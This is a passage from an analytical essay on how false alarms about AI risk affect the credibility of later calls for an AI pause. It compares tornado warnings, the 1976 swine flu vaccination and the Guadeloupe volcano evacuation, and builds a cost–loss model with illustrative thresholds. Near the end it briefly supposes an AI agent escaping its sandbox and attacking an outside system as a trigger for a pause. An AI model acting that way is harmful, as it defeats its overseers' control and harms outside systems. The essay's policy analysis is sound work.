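Every official US tornado warning comes from the same agency, so each false alarm counts against the same record. Calls to pause AI come from people with little in common, and a careful listener would hold a failed call only against the people who made it. But critics often speak of AI safety advocates, or even the whole AI industry, as a single source that has raised false alarms. To a listener who thinks this way, one group's rash call discredits a cautious researcher who had nothing to do with it.

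People who already think company heads issue AI warnings as advertising have little trust in those warnings to lose, so another false alarm may not change their view.

### Whether trust can recover

The danger from tornadoes is much the same each year, so a long record of false warnings is fairly good evidence of whether the next one will be false. AI is probably becoming more dangerous, so listeners who accept Scott Alexander's argument about growing dangers should lose less trust after a false alarm about AI than after one about a tornado, though many may not reason this way.

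The National Weather Service has many chances to repair its reputation, because it issues about 2,300 tornado warnings in a typical year and roughly 600 are right. In the flood model by Sawada and colleagues, five false alarms in a row would lower a community's trust score from 0.5 to zero.

Someone who calls for an AI pause has few opportunities of this kind. If companies heed the call and nothing bad happens, the warner gets no credit. If they ignore it and the worst happens, the warner's credibility recovers too late to help. Smaller disasters could restore some trust sooner, as the attack on Hugging Face may have done for people who worry about AI agents.

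### The 1976 swine flu campaign

Two alarms from 1976 resemble a call to pause AI more closely than any tornado warning does. In each case, a government took an expensive precaution against a rare disaster that experts thought possible, and the disaster did not happen.

In February 1976, US laboratories identified a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic in samples from army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Blood tests showed that it had infected more than 200 of them. People under 50 had no antibodies to it. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes what followed. Sencer and Millar were both insiders in the campaign and still defend the decision to put protection first, so they are not neutral witnesses.

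The government's advisers recommended vaccinating the population, although one wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait. Officials had to decide quickly because manufacturers had just finished that year's flu vaccine, and if farmers slaughtered their roosters as usual, there would be no fertilised eggs for making more for several months. In a memo to the health secretary, the officials argued that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness", which is the cost–loss rule in words.

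The campaign had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, at about $3 each. The virus did not spread. Some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* puts the number at 450, or one in 100,000, though some of them would have developed it without the vaccine. Officials halted the campaign on 16 December, and the new health secretary dismissed the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) the following February.

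Discover repeats a common claim that these events set off an "enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". Sencer and Millar describe plenty of distrust at the time. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for injuries, which made people suspect that something was wrong with it. Newspapers reported the campaign's cost as $1.9 billion, which was the total for a larger spending bill that included it. President Gerald Ford's prominent role, including photographs of his own vaccination, made the campaign look political.

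But Sencer and Millar give no figures for trust or vaccination in later years, so we can't tell from their account whether the backlash lasted. In February 1977 the government resumed vaccinating high-risk people with an ordinary flu vaccine. To test whether confidence had fallen, it would be better to compare the number who accepted that vaccine with the number vaccinated in 1975 than with the number in 1976. The 1976 campaign had doubled vaccination among high-risk people, so a return to the usual level would look like a collapse in confidence.

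Even if vaccination really did fall, the cause could have been either distrust of the officials who warned of a pandemic or fear of the vaccine. Sheltering from a tornado that never comes wastes only time, but some people believed that the swine flu vaccine had paralysed them. An AI pause could also do harm, for example by delaying a useful medicine, but its victims would be hard to identify. The swine flu campaign may therefore have caused more resentment than a needless AI pause would.

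### The 1976 evacuation in Guadeloupe

La Soufrière is a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Earthquakes beneath it became more frequent from July 1975, and a year later it exploded, covering nearby towns in ash. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Scientists judged that there was no immediate danger, the prefect (the French government's representative) asked people to resume normal life, and within two weeks almost everyone had returned.

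Activity continued to increase. In August scientists thought they had found fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign that molten rock was near the surface, and on 15 August the prefect ordered a full evacuation. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, report that about 73,600 people had to leave within a day and only about 2,000 refused. Many residents had fled and come back only weeks earlier, but this evidently did not make them ignore the order, since fewer than 3% stayed behind. However, officials had not ordered the earlier flight, so it had not damaged their credibility, and residents could feel the earthquakes for themselves.

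The volcano produced 26 explosions of steam and old rock over nine months, but the feared eruption never came, and the glass turned out to be from an eruption in 1530. Nobody died. Most evacuees stayed away until late in the year, and the evacuation cost about $342 million, or some $4,600 per evacuee. Komorowski, Morin and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges of Volcanic Crises on Small Islands States*, put the cost at about 60% of the island's annual output, not counting livestock and uninsured belongings.

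On 10 August a visiting expert estimated a 25% chance that molten rock was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, or about one in eight overall. Six days later, the prefect said there was one chance in 10,000 that nothing would happen. If he meant that a major eruption was almost certain, the quiet autumn that followed gave listeners overwhelming reason to doubt him but almost none to doubt the expert. People who demand an AI pause also have to choose between modest and confident estimates, and only a modest one can stay credible after a quiet year.

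Hincks and colleagues later asked seven volcanologists, including themselves, to estimate how strongly the evidence available in 1976 pointed to an eruption. The resulting model gave about a 40% chance of a major eruption as of 31 August, and a 50% chance of none. The volcanologists knew how the crisis had ended and admitted they could not fully set aside what science had learned since. Still, the result suggests the evacuation was a reasonable precaution, even though it proved unnecessary. An international committee had reached a similar view in November 1976.

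The experts also quarrelled in public. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories for a Paris institute, told residents they could go home, while the institute's director, Claude Allègre, argued for caution. Komorowski and colleagues report that officials wanted one clear answer and that many islanders came to distrust scientists from mainland France. Decades later, one former evacuee recalled listening to both professors and not knowing whom to believe. Prominent AI researchers also disagree in public about how dangerous AI is, so a listener who remembers a failed warning may blame the experts as a group.

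### What happened to trust in Guadeloupe

Chenet, Grancher and Redon (2014) found that the evacuation had left a bitter memory among residents, who believed that the authorities had failed to plan for an eruption and acted in haste. Komorowski and colleagues report that some people still think the evacuation was unnecessary, and that many suspect officials of using it to move business to the island's other main city, Pointe-à-Pitre. Officials had decided before the eruption to move banana exports there, and the evacuation sped up the move.

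There is much less evidence about whether people would leave again. Hincks and colleagues write of a "legacy of loss of trust" in scientists and authorities but do not measure it. *Vivre avec la mémoire de la catastrophe* (Reghezza-Zitt, Benitez and Devès, 2020) draws on 60 interviews from 2017 and 2019, mostly with people who had lived through the evacuation. Many were still angry or bitter. Some remembered people elsewhere on the island calling them "magma" and complaining that they smelled of sulphur.

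Yet the false alarm had made the danger more believable to the interviewees from the area near the volcano. Before 1976 some had thought the volcano was extinct, but when interviewed, all of them expected to have to leave again one day. Many said they were not worried because they trusted scientists or the authorities, and one 70-year-old said that people would evacuate if told to. Others sounded more resigned than trusting. A few had prepared by buying a house elsewhere.

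The sample limits what anyone can conclude. More than 80% of the interviewees were women, most were retired, and the researchers met many of them through local associations. Some evacuees never moved back, and they may have been among the most aggrieved. People who say they would leave may also not do so.

More recent surveys are less encouraging. *La Soufrière de Guadeloupe* (Gillet, Daudé and colleagues, 2023) found widespread ignorance of evacuation procedures and distrust of the government in 2020 and 2021. But the surveys took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and islanders had other reasons to distrust the French state, including its colonial past, so the surveys can't show how much of the distrust came from the 1976 evacuation.

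Only another evacuation order would directly test whether people comply, and there seems to have been none on a similar scale since. The volcano became more active in 2017, and there was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake in April 2018, according to *La Soufrière de Guadeloupe*, a project page from the French research agency CNRS.

The false alarm also did some good. Komorowski and colleagues report that the French government greatly increased funding for volcano monitoring, and that lessons from Guadeloupe helped officials manage an eruption on nearby St Vincent in 1979. An unnecessary AI pause could lead governments to fund better testing, which would make later warnings more accurate even if fewer people believed them.

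### Which conclusions carry over

The trade-off between false alarms and missed events applies to AI as much as to tornadoes, because it comes from uncertain evidence and doesn't depend on how people respond to warnings. People who wait for stronger evidence before calling for an AI pause will be too late more often, as tornado forecasters were after 2011, but nobody knows how much more often.

It is also reasonable to assume that a false alarm is more likely to weaken the next AI warning than to strengthen it, since false alarms have weakened people's response to road-salting advice and seasonal forecasts as well as to tornado warnings. But this assumption could be wrong in a particular case. Trainor and colleagues note that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods found no cry-wolf effect, and some of the Guadeloupe evacuees became more willing to leave.

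The size of the effect does not carry over. Researchers estimated how the response to tornado warnings changes when the false alarm ratio rises by ten points, among people who receive many similar warnings from one source. Almost no call to pause AI can be scored as correct or as a false alarm, so there is no false alarm ratio to put into their formulas. The tornado figures cannot safely be treated as a minimum or maximum either, because the effect could be close to zero among AI companies that can inspect their own systems and large among legislators who had only just been persuaded.

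How much a failed warning hurts the credibility of later ones probably also depends on whether anyone acted on it. Developers ignored the 2023 pause letter, so it barely affected them and gave them little to resent. In Carnation and Guadeloupe, people left their homes for a disaster that never came. If governments imposed an AI pause that later looked unnecessary, the companies and countries it had held back would have a much stronger reason to refuse the next one.

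## How much should lost credibility add to the cost of a premature pause call?

Someone deciding whether to call for an AI pause can count the damage a false alarm would do to later calls as a downside of calling now. A modest loss of credibility can raise the chance of harm needed to justify a call from 2% to between 3% and 7%, and much higher if few people are likely to act. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured most of the quantities behind them.

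The usual argument for tolerating false alarms leaves credibility out. The AI researcher who could not recall any case of crying wolf points out that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a wasted run up the hill, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. At that limit, the hundred runs, including the one for the real alarm, are together as bad as the attack they prevent. This is the cost–loss rule with a ratio of 1%, and it assumes that the villagers still respond to the hundredth alarm.

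It also assumes that the people who must act share the warner's cost–loss ratio. If theirs is higher, they have good reason to stop responding sooner.

### Adding the credibility cost

Let K be the credibility cost of a false alarm, C the cost of the pause, L the loss it would prevent and p the chance of that loss. If the warner stays silent, the expected cost is pL. If he calls for a pause and developers carry it out, the world pays C, and it also pays K if no harm was coming:

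expected cost of calling = C + (1 − p)K

Calling is better when this is less than pL, which means when:

p > (C + K) / (L + K)

Without a credibility cost, the threshold is the ordinary C/L. If C is 1% of L and K is 5% of L, the threshold rises from 1% to 5.7%. Each false alarm costs 6% of L instead of 1%, so the tolerable number of false alarms for each real one falls from 99 to about 16.

Here p, the figure to compare with the threshold, is the chance that harm would come without this pause and that the pause would prevent it. Someone may put the chance of an eventual AI catastrophe at 10% and still think there is only a 1% chance that a six-month pause this year would prevent it, in which case p is 1%.

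### What the credibility cost is made of

A false alarm does lasting damage only if people later need a warning and ignore it. K therefore has three parts:

K = π × Δq × (L − C)

π is the chance that someone will need to give a later warning and will give it. Δq is the fall in the chance that people heed that warning. L − C is what heeding it would have saved, after paying for the precaution.

Suppose C is 2% of L, π is 30% and a false alarm cuts the response to the next warning by 5 percentage points. K is then 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.98, or about 1.5% of L, and the threshold rises from 2% to 3.4%. If a false alarm instead cuts the response by 20 points, K is about 5.9% of L and the threshold is 7.4%. The table shows the threshold for other values of π.

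| Chance that a later warning is needed (π) | Response falls by 5 points | Response falls by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| 90% | 6.1% | 17% |

The bottom row covers people who are sure that AI will become dangerous but unsure when. They will almost certainly need their audience later, so they lose the most by calling for a pause too early. Someone who thinks the danger may not exist has less reason to protect their credibility, because they may never need it.

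The formula slightly overstates K because it counts only later warnings that turn out to be right. Some will be false, and people who ignore those avoid an unnecessary precaution. If each later call has a 10% chance of being right, K falls by about a fifth. If later calls would only just be worth heeding, there is no net loss when people stop responding to them.

### Why higher stakes do not make K negligible

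Some people think the possible harm from AI is so great that even a tiny chance of it justifies a pause. Under the ordinary rule, the threshold does fall towards zero as L grows. But the later warning also concerns a great harm, so K grows with L. This table keeps π at 30%.

| Cost of the pause as a share of the loss (C/L) | Ordinary threshold | Response falls by 5 points | Response falls by 20 points |
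|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

However large L becomes, the threshold is at least πΔq / (1 + πΔq), which is about 1.5% if the response falls by 5 points and 5.7% if it falls by 20 points.

This floor assumes the later harm is as bad as the present one. If the present danger is extinction and later ones would be only a tenth as bad, the floor for a 5-point fall drops to about 0.15%. The reverse case, where the later harm is worse, is more worrying. Suppose someone calls for a pause over a moderate harm, such as AI-written spam, and will later need to warn of something ten times worse. With C at 2% of the moderate harm, the threshold for the first call rises to about 15%, provided that the failed warning about spam makes listeners trust the later one less.

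### Calls that few people heed

So far the calculation has assumed that developers carry out the pause. If they do so only with probability q, the call prevents less harm but can still turn out false, and the threshold becomes:

p > (qC + K) / (qL + K)

With C at 2% of L, π at 30% and a 5-point fall in the response, a call that developers have an even chance of heeding is justified only if the chance of harm is at least 4.8%. If the chance that they heed it is one in ten, the threshold rises to about 15%. In the village example, poor compliance alone did not change when the boy should shout, but that example included no penalty for a false alarm.

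The figure of 15% depends heavily on how a false alarm reduces the response to later warnings. If only 10% of the audience would have acted, a fall of 5 percentage points halves the response. If a false alarm instead puts off a fixed share of those who would have acted, say one in twenty, the response falls from 10% to 9.5%. K then shrinks in proportion to q, and the threshold stays at 3.4% however few people listen. No study shows which pattern holds for AI.

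In September 2026 there were reasons to expect a low q. MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* reported that everyone its writer spoke to expected rivals to carry on if their own company paused. Ed Zitron, who runs a research firm, complained that nobody had given "a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means". Without one, a company would find it hard to carry out a request to slow down.

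The wording of a call can also affect q by influencing whether countries race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race to build superintelligence. When both are sure it is possible, they are more inclined to race. Moderate doubt widens the range of cases in which a mutual pause makes sense, because neither side is certain it could win. If real governments reason like this, a campaigner who insists that superintelligence is certain and close could make them less willing to pause.

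A company that pauses its own work doesn't have this problem. Its q is 100% because it doesn't need anyone else to agree. However, it may still fall behind its competitors.

### Pauses that work

If a pause prevents the harm, critics can still call the warning false, as some people do with the millennium bug. In the worst case the warner loses credibility whether or not the danger was real. The cost of calling is then always C + K, and the threshold is:

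p > (C + K) / L

This raises the threshold only from 3.4% to 3.5% for a 5-point fall in the response, and from 7.4% to 7.9% for a 20-point fall. The change is small because someone who warns when the chance is only a few per cent would look wrong more than nine times in ten anyway.

A pause may itself produce evidence that reduces K, as OpenAI's 11-day pause did by exposing flaws in the company's systems. If nobody looks for flaws during a pause, its supporters will have no such evidence to show.

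### What silence costs and what a correct call earns

A warner can lose trust by staying silent too. Missed tornadoes reduce trust in forecasters, and people may ask why AI experts who saw a disaster coming did not speak up. Let M be the cost of the credibility lost when a warner is silent before a harm, and G the value of the credibility gained when a warner's call proves right. The threshold becomes:

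p > (C + K) / (L + K + M + G)

M and G do little to offset K when harm is unlikely. If together they equal K, the threshold stays at 3.4%. If they are nine times as large as K, it falls to 3.0%. To bring it back to 2%, they would have to be 49 times as large, because a warner who acts on a 2% chance raises 49 false alarms for each correct one. They cannot be that large when a false alarm cuts the response by 5 points, since trust would have to change the response by 245 points and the response cannot change by more than 100.

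M and G matter much more when harm is likely. At a 10% chance of harm, the reputational gains and losses balance if M and G together are nine times K. At 50%, they balance if M and G together equal K. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 50% therefore has little reason to keep quiet to protect their reputation. But they gain G only if the harm happens, so a pause that prevents the harm earns them none of it.

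A false alarm can also do some good, which offsets K directly. *Should we cry “wolf”?*, an online post, imagines shepherds who notice a wolf the size of a chihuahua. If they raise the alarm and nobody comes, they can later cite the lack of response to argue for better defences. If the villagers come, they get practice. If the shepherds say nothing, they may ignore a slightly bigger wolf, and then a full-sized one. The post also gives a case for silence, because villagers take "wolf" to mean a big one that will eat them all and will think the shepherds lied.

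If the precedent and practice gained from a premature pause are worth as much as the credibility lost, the threshold for calling one returns to about 2%. The better volcano monitoring that followed the Guadeloupe evacuation is one such benefit, though nobody has compared its value with that of the trust lost.

### Which of these numbers does the evidence constrain?

All the inputs are illustrative, but there is more evidence for some than for others.

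| Input | Value used | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost–loss ratio (C/L) | 1% or 2% | One scenario gives a rough scale, but the value placed on a catastrophe is a judgment |
| Chance that a later warning is needed (π) | 30% | None beyond the warner's own forecast |
| Fall in the response (Δq) | 5 or 20 points | Weather studies suggest a small fall in most cases, but nobody has measured it for AI |
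| Chance that developers act (q) | 10% to 100% | They ignored the 2023 letter and have acted on part of Amodei's advice |
| Trust lost by silence or gained by a correct call (M and G) | Multiples of K | Missed tornadoes reduce trust, but their effect is hard to compare with that of false alarms |

The weather studies provide the best evidence on Δq, but mostly for a long record of false alarms, and the tornado surveys disagree about whether false alarms reduce the response at all. Sawada and colleagues note that Ripberger and colleagues found a significant effect only for the longer record, not for recent false alarms. Five points is probably too high for one false tornado warning, but it may be too low for listeners who have heard only two or three pause calls.

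In the flood model, if the community starts out half prepared, one false alarm adds damage equal to about 4% of an unprotected loss to the next flood. That is close to a 5-point fall in the response. But Sawada and colleagues chose without data how much a false alarm reduces trust, so the agreement is no evidence that 5 points is right.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a sense of scale for C and L. It models a leading AI company that first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then resumes development. In one scenario, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, and the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 8%.

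Gan does not convert the risk and the services into a common unit. If lost services were the only harm from a pause, a cost–loss ratio of 2% would mean that losing control of AI is about seven times as bad as losing five years of those services. Many people would call it far worse, which would lower the ratio. But a country that pauses could also lose its lead over a rival, which would raise the ratio. Gan treats that loss as a limit on the delay and does not put a value on it.

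The scenario also shows how uncertain C is. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, this policy can give up as little as 4.1% of the services. Gan takes the main inputs from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

For catastrophic harms, estimating C/L more precisely would not help much, because once the ratio is well below 1%, the threshold depends almost entirely on π and Δq, the two inputs with the least evidence about AI.

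### Does the credibility cost invite endless delay?

A critic can object that a cautious researcher could always use K as an excuse to stay silent and save his credibility for later, because there will always be better evidence next year. Grace (2021) interprets Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence to mean that no future development will prove the danger clearly enough to make alarm socially acceptable instead of embarrassing. If Yudkowsky is right, anyone who waits for such a development will wait until it is too late.

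But K raises the threshold only to a particular number, so a growing danger will eventually pass it. Suppose the chance of a harm that a pause would prevent is 1.5% this year and doubles every year. With C at 2% of L and no credibility cost, the warner should speak in the second year, when the chance is 3%. If a false alarm would cut the response by 5 points, he should wait until the third year, and if by 20 points, until the fourth. Waiting until the third year instead of the second adds a 3% chance that the harm occurs before he calls for a pause, and waiting until the fourth adds about 9%, which is a serious risk.

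K is also zero if this is the last chance to act, because there is no later warning to protect. In that case π is zero and the threshold falls back to C/L. The same holds for someone who would never speak up, because he would never use his credibility. Anyone who cites K as a reason to stay quiet should therefore be able to say what he is saving his credibility for, and at what probability he would use it.

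The objection is stronger as a claim about how people behave. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 people, which found them reluctant to warn of unlikely but severe risks for fear of blame. In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a virus killing millions, which a $10 billion vaccine programme could prevent. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they were anonymous. In another, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for raising an unlikely but major AI risk than for raising a likely but smaller one.

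K is the cost to everyone who might need the next warning, and it doesn't include the warner's embarrassment. The virus example shows how much the two can differ. At the $10.8 million per death that Cho and Kurdzo used, even one million deaths would be a loss of nearly $11 trillion, so the ordinary threshold is about 0.1%. Staying silent at a 5% chance would be right only if K were about 5% of that loss. With π at 30%, one false alarm would have to cut the response to the next warning by about 17 percentage points. That is possible, but an expert who stays silent should have a reason to believe it.

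The formula also leaves out a drawback of waiting. It compares calling for a pause now with never calling for one, but the warner could also call later, and a later pause may achieve less. In Gan's scenario, safety researchers need at least 17 months, with all of the company's computing power, to make the most advanced model safe enough. The company has at most 30 months to develop it before a rival could take the lead. If it did no safety research for the first 13 months, it would be too late to make the model safe enough within that time. Gan also notes that later research may be more productive, which is an advantage of waiting, but a late pause cannot undo the risks people have already faced.

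### Pause calls that cost less credibility

A warner can reduce K by stating the odds honestly. If no harm comes, a listener's confidence in the warner should fall from 50% to 47% if the warner had put the chance of harm at 10%, but to 9% if the warner had put it at 90%. Assume the listener's chance of acting on a call equals that confidence. If C is 2% of L and π is 30%, K is then 0.8% of L for the 10% claim and 12% of L for the 90% claim.

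Suppose the warner thinks the chance is 10%. If he says so, the call is worth about 3.3% of L on average, after allowing for lost credibility. If he says 90% and this persuades every listener to act, the immediate benefit doubles from 4% to 8% of L. But the expected loss from reduced credibility rises from under 1% to about 11% of L, so the call does more harm than good. Exaggeration does more good than harm only if the warner has little need of the same audience later.

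Real listeners may not adjust so neatly, but Caviola and colleagues found that people considered a warner more trustworthy and less to blame for a risk that did not occur if the warner had said how likely it was. This fits the road-salting and token experiments, where probabilities protected trust better than plain advice did.

An expiry date limits C, because the pause lapses unless someone makes a fresh case for it. It also stops opponents from declaring the warning false after one quiet month. But the warner can no longer put off admitting error forever, so they are more likely to lose some credibility with a dated call. That loss should be small if the stated odds were low. The 2023 letter had a time limit for the pause but no date for the harm, so its signatories got little of this benefit.

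A group could also make its call conditional by asking companies to agree to stop a certain kind of training if, for example, an agent escapes its sandbox and attacks an outside system. If that never happens, the group has raised no false alarm. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes something similar for emergencies in general. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans with a public registry, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies could also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act.

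An agreed trigger may also make a joint response more likely. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people preferred to cooperate but stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold was, because each expected the others to hold back.

Conditions don't remove the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Mengesha points out that a trigger that goes off too easily erodes credibility and creates pressure to relax the standard, while one that is too hard to set off lets harm build up unnoticed. Companies may also loosen their conditions. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow it to lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without them.

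Warners could also ask for less when the evidence is weak. In a reply to *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, one reader suggested copying counter-terrorism officials, who agree in advance on alert levels and the response to each. A low level might require only extra testing, while the highest might require a halt. People would probably resent a false alarm at a low level less because it would disrupt their work less, and warners would not have to choose between staying silent and demanding a full pause.

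Caviola and colleagues recommend letting experts warn anonymously. This should reduce embarrassment, but it also prevents listeners from checking a warner's record. A panel that published its members' combined forecasts without naming them could build its own record while protecting them from individual blame.

None of this removes doubts about motive. The investor Michael Burry, for example, argued that a slowdown could strengthen the largest AI companies, as reported in VICE's *Why One of AI’s Biggest CEOs Is Suddenly Asking the Industry*. Company heads can answer such doubts better by accepting some of the losses from a pause than by stating better odds. As in the evacuation game that Rigos and colleagues analysed, a warning is easier to believe when the warner loses something by giving it. A company that stops its own training before asking others to stop accepts such a loss, and it can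 spend the time on safety research.
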